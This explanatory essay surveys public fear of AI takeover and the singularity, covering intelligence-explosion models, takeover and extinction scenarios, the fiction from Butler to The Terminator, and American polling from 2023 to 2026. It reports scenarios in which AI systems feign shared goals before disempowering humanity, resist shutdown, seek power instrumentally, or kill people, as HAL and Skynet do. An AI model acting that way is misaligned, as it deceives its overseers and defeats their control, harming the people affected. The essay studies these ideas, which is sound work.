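# Public fear of an AI takeover and the singularity, and how philosophers have answered it

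## What do people fear when they fear the singularity?

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer foresee or steer events. For decades, the idea was discussed mainly by a few mathematicians and science-fiction writers. Today many people who would never use the word say they expect artificial intelligence to escape human control or to end humanity. Their fears vary. Some imagine a plague, some a coup, and others a comfortable world in which human decisions no longer matter. Still others fear the future because they cannot picture it at all.

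Behind much of this lies a single argument about what happens once machines can design better machines.

### The intelligence explosion

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The philosopher David Chalmers later formalized the argument.

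Good left the repetition implicit. The philosopher Toby Ord makes it explicit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), describing how one AI system builds a second, which builds a third, each better than the last at intellectual work, including building AI. Suppose engineers take twelve months to build the first system, which takes six months to build its successor, which takes three, and so on. If the halving never stopped, every later generation would arrive within 24 months of the start, because 12 + 6 + 3 + … adds up to 24. In mathematical terms, this process has a singularity at month 24.

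A common model of the process is dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into further progress. When r equals 1, capability grows exponentially. When r is greater than 1, the curve becomes vertical at a fixed date. Ord points out that growth can also fall between these cases. If the rate of progress is A log A, growth outruns every exponential but never becomes vertical. A vertical curve also requires the time for each feedback cycle to shrink towards zero, and he expects the fastest period of growth to end when that time can shrink no further. He doubts that anyone in the field believes capability will become infinite. Growth would level off, perhaps many orders of magnitude above where it began.

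Good's argument concerns how fast machine intelligence could grow, and it doesn't show that the machine would harm anyone. He opened his paper with a hopeful sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who fear the singularity fear that this condition would not be met.

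Whether the explosion can happen is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has changed quickly. Critics such as the AI researcher François Chollet, cited in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), expect diminishing returns or other basic constraints to stop it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes the possibility seriously. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper cites Anthropic's report that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026.

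Chan and colleagues list four frictions: ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and some steps take time, such as training runs that last months. For the first, they use estimates of the "returns to research effort", a number that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If such values held after full automation and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Both conditions are very uncertain. For instance, the limited data suggest that an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do. Chan and colleagues also say that automation has not yet raised productivity enough to set off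 an explosion, though it is probably getting close.

An intelligence explosion is expected to produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that surpasses every human only at chess or proving theorems does not qualify.

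### Vinge's singularity and Kurzweil's

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" for this prospect in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He chose the word because he expected a point at which people would have to discard their existing models of the world. He noted that John von Neumann had used it before him. According to Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase, von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of accelerating progress approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, while Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential. Vinge thought this intelligence might come from a computer, a large network, a close union of people and machines, or biology, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

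Vinge thought Good had described the runaway growth in machine intelligence but passed over its most disturbing consequences. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought fear would not stop anyone from building it. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", the economic and military advantage of each advance would keep the work going, and a ban would only ensure that somebody else built it first.

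The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), looks forward to the singularity. He expects people to merge with AI as nanotechnology connects their brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying human intelligence millions of times over by about 2045. He bases the date on the falling price of computation, and estimates that a dollar in the early 2020s bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. For Kurzweil, too, "singularity" is a metaphor for a change that people cannot comprehend with their present minds, but he expects those minds to improve quickly enough to keep up. This makes him more hopeful than Vinge, who expected the change to leave unaided humans behind. He still warns that if humanity fails to meet the challenges on the way, "our very survival is in question".

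### Four different fears

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that writers on the dangers of AI often bundle separate claims together, and that they should distinguish human extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment. Evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Someone who predicts extinction, unlike someone who predicts disempowerment, has to explain why nobody would survive or adapt, given that people live all over the planet in very different circumstances. Neither prediction requires a hostile or conscious machine, since a system pursuing a badly specified goal could do the damage.

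**Extinction fear** is the fear that AI will kill all or nearly all people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell one version in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* retells their story, in which a superintelligent AI looks for ways to gain power and releases a highly contagious virus. The infection seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and the AI knows that people will turn to it for cures. They offer the story as one possible path. According to AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book, their more general claim is that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default.

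**Takeover fear** is the fear that AI systems will gain power over people against their will, whether or not people survive. AI 2027, a detailed scenario from 2025, describes how this might happen. AI systems appear to share human goals, so people give them more and more autonomy. Everything seems to go well until the systems have enough hard power to disempower humanity, which they then do without needing to win a war. Lawyers and officials usually call this "loss of control". According to Inside Privacy's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, it could happen if systems learned to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

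A takeover can end in extinction, which is one reason people so easily merge the two fears. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* describes one ending of the same scenario, in which the systems kill everyone by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres. The forecasters later moved their date for superintelligence to 2034 and gave no new date for the end of humanity. But a reader may find the seizure of power plausible and the killing far-fetched, or may fear subjection more than death.

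**Gradual loss of agency** is the fear that people will hand over the decisions that shape their lives one at a time, each for a reason that makes sense in that case, without AI ever seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a booming economy in which firms that keep humans in charge lose out to firms that let AI decide. The share of income that goes to human labour, about 60 percent in the United States for over a century, falls towards zero. People may still live well on investments or a basic income, but AI systems make a growing share of the economic decisions. In the end almost all economic activity serves AI operations, such as vast computing facilities running calculations that no human understands or wants. Governments funded by taxes on AI profits have less reason to listen to citizens. None of this requires a sudden jump in AI capability,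 so a person can reject Good's intelligence explosion and still have this fear.

**Fear of an unpredictable future** is harder to put into a story, because the fear is that nobody can predict what comes next. Vinge wrote that science-fiction authors had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In the closest he came to a scenario, researchers tweak a few parameters on a model, expecting little because every earlier model has been inert, and this one wakes up. For what happens a day or a month later, he offered only an analogy, the rise of humankind among the animals. A milder form of this fear concerns ordinary life. Kurzweil observes that children born when he was writing would be finishing college at about the time of his singularity, and he admits he cannot say with confidence what life will be like after it. Parents who believe him have little idea what to prepare their children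 for, even if everything turns out well.

### "Existential risk" and "p(doom)"

Two specialist terms don't line up with these four fears, which adds to the confusion. One is existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, lists four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a technologically mature but irremediably flawed civilisation, and a good start followed by ruin. A takeover that everyone survives can therefore be an existential catastrophe, and so can the booming economy that Kulveit and colleagues describe, if people never regain their influence.

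In one respect, Bostrom's definition covers less than people ordinarily fear. He uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that originated on Earth, and he holds that if people changed themselves into another kind of being, this need not be a catastrophe in any sense. By that definition, humanity could easily survive Kurzweil's merger, but the merger could still horrify someone who wants human beings of the present sort to continue to exist.

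A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, collects some examples for the news site Axios. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent and Hinton between 10 and 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 percent, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. These figures may not be comparable because, as Scribner notes, some people mean literal extinction by "doom", and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Despite its title, Scribner's article also covers cyberattacks and the centralisation of power. Hinton said on CNN that anybody who gives such a number is "really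 just making a wild guess", so the figures are better evidence of how worried a person is than of how great the danger is.

### Fear, anxiety, panic and "hysteria"

The terms for the emotion need to be as precise as the terms for the danger. Fear has a definite object, such as a lion in plain view. Anxiety concerns a threat whose nature or existence is uncertain. Panic is hasty, unconsidered behaviour.

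Bostrom's example of a cave helps to distinguish fear from anxiety. If people cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for them even if it is empty, and it is rational to stay out when the expected harm of entering outweighs the benefit. Their unease at the entrance is anxiety, and it is not foolish just because no one has confirmed that there is a lion. The story of the engineered virus invites fear because it describes a specific threat. Vinge's wall produces something closer to anxiety, whose value philosophers dispute. Neither emotion implies panic, and a person may be very frightened of AI but do no more than write to a legislator.

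Doctors once used "hysteria" as a diagnosis, mostly of women, and in everyday speech the word still implies that the problem lies with the frightened person. Someone who dismisses the fear of AI as hysteria is describing the people who feel it, and has not addressed whether the machines are dangerous. People can panic about a real danger, or stay calm because they have not noticed it.

Any fear of AI raises two questions. The first is which stories, experiences, institutions and habits of mind led people to hold it. The second is whether it is warranted, given what anyone can know about the danger. Answering one does not settle the other, since someone who first learned to fear intelligent machines from a film may still be right about them.

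## Where did the fear of machine takeover come from?

People imagined intelligent machines long before they feared being ruled by them. In the *Iliad*, golden attendants with minds and voices faithfully serve the god Hephaestus. Cave and Dihal (2018), in *The automaton chronicles*, trace the first "killer robot" to the *Argonautica*, in which the bronze giant Talos guards Crete by throwing boulders at invaders. Talos did not threaten the islanders themselves. According to the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), the model for stories about creations that turn on their makers is Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), although its creature is flesh and blood rather than a machine. Shelley wrote about a single creature and its maker, and the idea that machines as a whole might displace humanity appeared in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

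### From Butler to HAL

In June 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He argued that machines were evolving, and that their usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among animals. People were giving them ever more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would one day serve them as intellect had served humans. He concluded that humans were building their own successors and would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.

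Butler described people slowly losing their independence to machines, writing that "day by day we are becoming more subservient to them". He did not predict a massacre. He thought machines would probably treat people well, much as people treat their horses, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. He still called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (Butler imagines a fertile union between two steam engines), but it contains both the fear of a takeover and the fear of gradually losing agency, a century before Good wrote about an intelligence explosion.

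The Czech writer Karel Čapek added the extermination of humanity in his play *R.U.R.* (1920). A factory mass-produces artificial workers called robots, from a Czech word for forced labour. People stop working and having children, and the robots revolt and kill everyone but one man. Čapek later insisted that he had imagined the robots, which were not made of metal, as "biological machines", according to Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021). The robots are exploited labourers, and the play draws on the fear of an uprising from below as much as on fear of technology.

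Isaac Asimov grew tired of this plot. He called the fear behind it the "Frankenstein complex" and considered it a prejudice that good engineering could answer. In his stories of the 1940s, the Three Laws of Robotics require every robot to avoid harming people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order. But the broadcaster KQED notes in a survey of AI in film that the hero of the film *I, Robot* fights a robot rebellion despite the laws.

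The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, worried about machines that obey. In a 1960 essay in *Science*, he warned that a machine might pursue the purpose its makers had given it in ways they had not foreseen, and too fast for them to intervene. He argued that they should therefore be sure it was the purpose they really wanted. Elsewhere he illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for the death of their son.

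HAL, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is closer to Wiener's warning than to Čapek's revolt. It kills crew members because it ranks the mission above their lives. A scientist interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) called this "an error of specification from a software standpoint".

### Four hopes, each with its fear

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the ideas in 300 works of fiction and non-fiction into four hopes, each paired with a fear. A loss of control turns each hope into its fear. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented these eight hopes and fears as scenarios to a representative British sample of 1,078 people, in random order and without showing which were paired. Respondents who had heard of AI rated each scenario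 from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). The table counts scores of 1 to 3 as concern.

| Hope | Concerned | Paired fear | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality: AI medicine lets people live forever | 21% | Inhumanity: people become more machine than human | 38% |
| Ease: computers take over daily tasks | 13% | Obsolescence: machines replace the need for people | 51% |
| Gratification: AI becomes the perfect friend | 30% | Alienation: people prefer AI to each other | 51% |
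| Dominance: AI strengthens "our" military | 34% | Uprising: computers become more powerful than people | 45% |

*The Terminator* (1984) illustrates the last pair. The hope is that AI will give an army power over its enemies. To do that, the AI must respond faster than human commanders can, and it must control real weapons. In the films, the American military therefore builds Skynet, a defence network that can act alone, and puts it in charge of the nuclear arsenal. But a system that can identify a threat and strike without waiting for orders can also identify its owners as the threat. In the plot summary in Reason's *The Terminator* (2024), Skynet becomes sentient, perceives humanity as a threat and attacks, first with the world's nuclear weapons and then with an army. Dihal argued more generally in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would need to fulfil people's hopes also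 give them the autonomy not to.

The British answers fit this account. Only 17 percent of respondents were excited about AI strengthening the military, which Cave and Dihal class as a hope, and twice as many were concerned. Cave and colleagues acknowledge that some respondents may simply have disliked powerful weapons, whoever owns them. They also admit that their wording for obsolescence overlapped with alienation, because it mentioned relationships as well as jobs.

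### The warnings of 2014 to 2025

Until 2014, machine takeover was mainly a subject for novelists, film-makers and a small circle of theorists. That year Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine far cleverer than people could be impossible to control. Acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off would help a machine achieve almost any goal, so it might seek power as a means to whatever goal it had. Dejan Grba, a hostile critic, objects in *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) that nobody has reason to expect software with a fixed goal to adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but Bostrom's argument does not require it to.

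Stephen Hawking brought the warning to people who were unlikely to read Bostrom. In May 2014, he and three other scientists, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in *The Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December, he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Elon Musk called AI perhaps the greatest existential threat. In *Will the Machines Ever Rise Up?*, Truthdig quotes Ian Sample, *The Guardian*'s science editor, who attributed a surge of interest in the subject to "apocalyptic pronouncements from scientists and entrepreneurs".

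In March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter eventually gathered almost 34,000 signatures. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The makers of a product rarely say publicly that it might kill everyone, and laypeople could now base their fear on warnings from the people building AI.

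In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares dropped most of the argument's remaining qualifications in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that called for an international halt to advanced AI development. The book was already on sale when a resignation caused worldwide alarm in September 2026.

These warnings developed alongside science fiction. Grba points out that the genre has inspired several generations of scientists and engineers, and that ideas flow in both directions. Vinge wrote novels, and *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI, prompted the *Independent* article by Hawking and his colleagues. This makes it hard to separate the influence of films from that of experts.

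### Thirty years of newspaper coverage

*Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) measured how often the fear reached ordinary readers. Fast and Horvitz collected every *New York Times* article from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million, and kept the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers rated each of the more than 8,000 paragraphs for relevance to AI and for optimism or pessimism, and marked any hopes and concerns it expressed. One of the concerns was loss of control, for which Fast and Horvitz gave Skynet as an example.

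The share of articles discussing AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the thirty-year period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. Yet the share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control more than tripled from its level in the 1980s, so growth in AI coverage cannot explain the increase.

The trend rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole period. To avoid missing any, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph if even one of its three readers marked the concern. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about a fifth of the marked paragraphs did not express it. Requiring two readers to mark it removed those errors but missed 41 percent of the genuine cases. They also trained a program on the newspaper data to find fear of losing control in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar trend. The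 trend is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one newspaper, though Reddit users also read the news.

Obozintsev found a similar mixture in a thesis on how three major newspapers and a cable network covered AI. Presenting AI as a "Pandora's box" or "Frankenstein's monster" was one of the two most common ways of framing it, but most coverage was positive.

### Do films cause the fear?

*Return of the killer robots* (World Economic Forum, 2019) reported that the BBC had asked whether *Terminator: Dark Fate*, released that year, could do for AI what *Jaws* did for sharks. Many experts assume that films can make people fear AI in this way. In the summer of 2020, Chubb and colleagues interviewed 25 scholars of AI and related fields about which stories dominate public discussion, who tells them and which are missing. The scholars described a split between stories of threat and stories in which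 AI solves everything, and most often blamed the media, science-fiction writers and large technology companies. They named *The Terminator* more than any other film, followed by *2001*. They said stories about everyday uses were missing, partly because much of AI's useful work happened in factories, farms and supply chains, where storytellers seldom go.

These interviews are evidence of what experts believe about the public. The scholars were not reporting what had frightened anyone, and Chubb and colleagues say they did not study the stories themselves. Some interviewees also thought the stories were misleading because they considered human-level AI science fiction. That judgement was easier to hold in 2020 than it is now, when AI writes most of the code at one AI company.

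Film cannot have invented the fear, since Butler wrote his letter three decades before the first cinema audiences. It could still have spread the fear, but the most direct test here suggests otherwise. Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of twelve robot films they had seen and measured their negative attitudes towards robots. People who had seen more of the films, friendly or frightening, had somewhat more positive attitudes (a correlation of −0.28 with the negative-attitude score). Three films with likeable robots, including *WALL-E*, were individually associated with slightly more positive attitudes. *The Terminator* had no significant association.

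This does not show that robot films calm people. Those who already like robots probably watch more films about them, and Riek and colleagues recruited almost half their participants at a screening of *Blade Runner*. They also asked about dealing with robots, but someone can be at ease with a robot in the room and still fear a superintelligence. To isolate the effect of a film, researchers would have to randomly assign people to watch it or something else, then measure their fear of takeover weeks later.

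People's own accounts also give little support to the *Jaws* theory. When Cave and colleagues asked people how they would describe AI to a friend, only 14 of the 622 who answered mentioned fiction. The politics site Good Authority describes an American survey about autonomous weapons in which few people cited science fiction as a reason for their opposition. The researchers concluded that science fiction shapes opinion only among people deeply immersed in it. But people often don't know what has influenced them, and a viewer may stay afraid long after forgetting the film.

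Media exposure alone does not easily explain one British result. Tabloids often illustrate even harmless AI news with a picture of the Terminator, and Cave and colleagues expected people with lower incomes and less education to have seen more of this. Yet that group was less likely to have heard that computers might become more powerful than people (39 percent, against 47 percent of the better-off group). Films may affect what people picture more than whether they are afraid. A quarter of those who described AI mentioned robots, although most AI has no body. Someone who expects a metal soldier may overlook a program that makes decisions about loans or jobs.

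### Are the stories different in Japan?

If stories produce the fear, people in countries with friendlier stories should be less afraid, and Japan is the usual example. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat from Japanese comics and television, and says that Japanese fiction more often shows intelligent machines as friends or tools. One scholar interviewed by Chubb and colleagues called the fear of robots a preoccupation of western Europeans and their descendants that people in Japan do not share. Cave and colleagues report that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive about having AI as a friend.

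That last finding concerns companionship, which Cave and Dihal classify under the hope of gratification. A person can welcome a robot friend and still fear that AI will escape human control. The stories also differ less than the two mascots suggest, since Hollywood made *WALL-E* and put loyal droids in *Star Wars*. Even a proven difference in fear would not show that fiction caused it, because Japan differs from Britain and America in many other ways. Comparative evidence has also been limited. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) notes that surveys of public opinion on AI had often been confined to Western, English-speaking countries, where the Terminator is widely known.

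## How many people are afraid, and of what?

In polls, the share of Americans who seem to fear that AI will end humanity ranges from 4 to 73 percent. Opinion has shifted since 2023, but much of this range comes from differences in the questions. Some polls that journalists cite as evidence of the fear asked about something else, such as elections or the economy.

### A question repeated since 2023

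On 3 April 2023, soon after the open letter calling for a pause in AI training, the online polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about one possibility: that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, or 46 percent in all. YouGov put the same question to 1,989 adults on 20 November 2023, and the total was 43 percent. About a year later it was 36 percent in a survey of 1,110 adults with almost the same wording, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

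The three-point drop during 2023 is small enough to ignore. The ten-point difference is too large to be due to chance alone, although a different sample or the slight change in wording might explain part of it. The fear did not grow steadily as chatbots spread.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was still about the same among conservatives, at 44 percent. Because the polls were more than three years apart, they do not show when liberals became more worried, and the alarm of September 2026 may have had little to do with the increase.

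### Did the wording create the worry?

Critics of the first YouGov poll suspected that the questions just before the one about extinction had frightened respondents. One was about AI overtaking human intelligence, and another, about the proposed pause, mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". The extinction question also seemed to presuppose that AI could end the human race.

YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens on 7–11 April 2023. For this poll, it dropped the question about machine intelligence and moved the one about a pause later. Respondents first considered whether humanity might end from any cause within ten, a hundred, a thousand or a million years. They then rated how likely AI was to end humanity, and did the same for eight other causes, including nuclear weapons, an asteroid and an alien invasion. Everyone except those who considered extinction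 by AI impossible then said how concerned they were about it.

The result hardly changed. Eighteen percent were very concerned and 28 percent somewhat concerned, again a total of 46 percent, and 10 percent thought it impossible. The critics' explanation now looks weak, but it could still be right, because YouGov changed several things at once and their effects could have cancelled out. Removing an alarming introduction might lower concern, while listing nine ways for humanity to die out might raise it.

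The poll offers some evidence that the list did raise concern. Before YouGov had named any cause, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66 percent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov treats this as an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than the general event that includes it. Strictly, the fallacy is about probability and these people were rating their concern, but naming a cause evidently makes people more likely to report concern.

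YouGov also randomly assigned respondents to one of three wordings of the pause question. Support for a pause was 57 percent with no arguments attached, 61 percent when the question cited the technology leaders' letter, and 60 percent when it cited both the letter and its critics. With about 330 people per wording, each figure has a margin of error of more than five points, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect of wording.

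### "Concerned" is not "likely"

Someone can think extinction very unlikely and still be concerned about it because so much is at stake. Answers about likelihood and concern differed in YouGov's second poll, where 62 percent thought an act of God at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but only 42 percent were concerned about one. For AI the figures were close, at 44 percent and 46 percent, though the same people did not necessarily give both answers.

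Other pollsters have asked different questions. On 14 April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) asked 2,444 adults about the most likely threats to humanity's existence. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 adult citizens could choose up to three likely causes of extinction. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 adults whether AI was likely to destroy humanity, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Public First asked 2,064 adults to rate that risk in a poll for Politico, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The latest figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

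| Fieldwork | Poll | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | At least somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | YouGov | AI at least somewhat likely to end it | 44% |
| 14 April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | AI is the most likely threat to humanity's existence | 4% |
| 14–16 August 2025 | YouGov | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction | 16% |
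| 23–27 October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, in The Express Tribune | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Released 30 September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The 46 percent and the 4 percent come from the same month, but they are compatible because people concerned about AI can be just as concerned about other threats. One American in ten was concerned about all nine of YouGov's causes. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), a pandemic (53 percent) and climate change (52 percent). When people have to choose, most of those who worry about AI choose something else. In August 2025, 55 percent picked nuclear war and 34 percent picked climate change. Two months later, most people in the Yahoo/YouGov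 sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity, which is consistent with the August result if they thought nuclear war was even more likely.

The Politico figure depends on which answers are counted as fear. Seventeen percent considered it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. A newspaper could accurately report that one American in six, more than a third or nearly two-thirds shared the fear. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so one respondent may have had a 2 percent chance in mind and another 40 percent.

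Quinnipiac asked respondents how concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", which is a lower bar because something can threaten survival without ending it. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned, twice the share in YouGov's first poll, but the questions were worded too differently for anyone to conclude that strong concern had doubled.

Answers also depend on the time frame in the question. Rethink Priorities estimated that 9 percent of American adults thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 percent within fifty. A question with no time limit also counts people who expect extinction later than that.

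In contrast, according to a figure attributed to the Seismic Foundation, which surveys public attitudes to AI, concern about loss of control fell from 67 to 36 percent. Yet the foundation's own 2025 report, based on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, describes concern about AI as close to becoming mainstream. The two percentages show a trend only if they come from the same question and comparable samples, and a change of format could easily produce a 31-point gap. In Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025), 85 percent of 1,509 adults were concerned about losing human oversight when they rated that issue on its own scale, though almost a third of those were only "somewhat" concerned. Far fewer would probably have picked it as one of their main worries. A switch from rating each issue to choosing the main ones could plausibly explain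 the Seismic figure, but this is only a guess.

### Before and after 8 September 2026

Chapman University released its annual Survey of American Fears on 20 October 2026 but had collected the answers in the spring, as Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) points out. The results therefore can't be a reaction to the alarm of 8 September. Tangermann (2026), in *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI*, wrote that the fear had "reached a fever pitch", under a headline comparing it with the fear of a loved one getting cancer.

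The comparison with illness is also weaker than it looks. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the two AI fears that ranked above a loved one's serious illness were of AI "harming the political process", in third place, and AI "hurting the economy", in seventh. Neither is a fear of takeover or extinction. The survey ranks each fear by the percentage of people who are afraid or very afraid of it, which was 58.9 percent for a loved one's serious illness. Both answers count equally, so a higher rank means that more people have a fear, though they may have it only mildly.

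The ranking also doesn't show that an existing fear grew. In 2025 Chapman University asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2 percent of respondents. The two AI fears in the 2026 top ten are different. Ashley Wendell Kranjac, a sociologist at Chapman, cautioned that the top ten "doesn't tell the full story".

Other polls confirm that Americans were uneasy well before September. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers 3,488 adults surveyed on 22–28 June. Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. Nearly all of that rise came between 2022 and 2023, and the figure has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), also from before the alarm, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose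 from 31 to 39 percent in a year, returning to its 2023 level. The Yahoo/YouGov poll in which a majority thought AI likely to destroy humanity was taken more than ten months before the alarm.

Measuring what the alarm changed would require putting the same question to similar people shortly before and shortly after it. Quinnipiac came fairly close with one question. In its September poll, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. The warnings evidently did little to change what Americans expected from AI in their own lives, though they may still have changed what people thought about human survival. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported rising worry after that week's warnings.

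Polls taken after the alarm also asked what should happen next, and the answers again depended on the options. When Public First offered Americans two choices, 48 percent wanted to pause AI development because it was already "good enough", and 31 percent wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30 percent wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, also found that the public wanted to slow development but not stop it. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which more than half of respondents considered a slowdown good and nearly three in four said technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm. Some of the people who chose a pause in the Public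 First poll may have wanted something between pausing and continuing.

### Fear of machines and fear of people

Quinnipiac's 73 percent may include people who do not fear a takeover, because the survival question did not specify who would be in control. A respondent who pictured a terrorist with an AI-designed virus could answer "very concerned" without expecting any machine to disobey. When Quinnipiac asked in the same poll which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found that most Americans did worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but this was not the most common worry in its poll either.

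In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet about half of Politico's respondents thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. Many Americans apparently think these leaders are sincere about the danger but do not trust them to deal with it.

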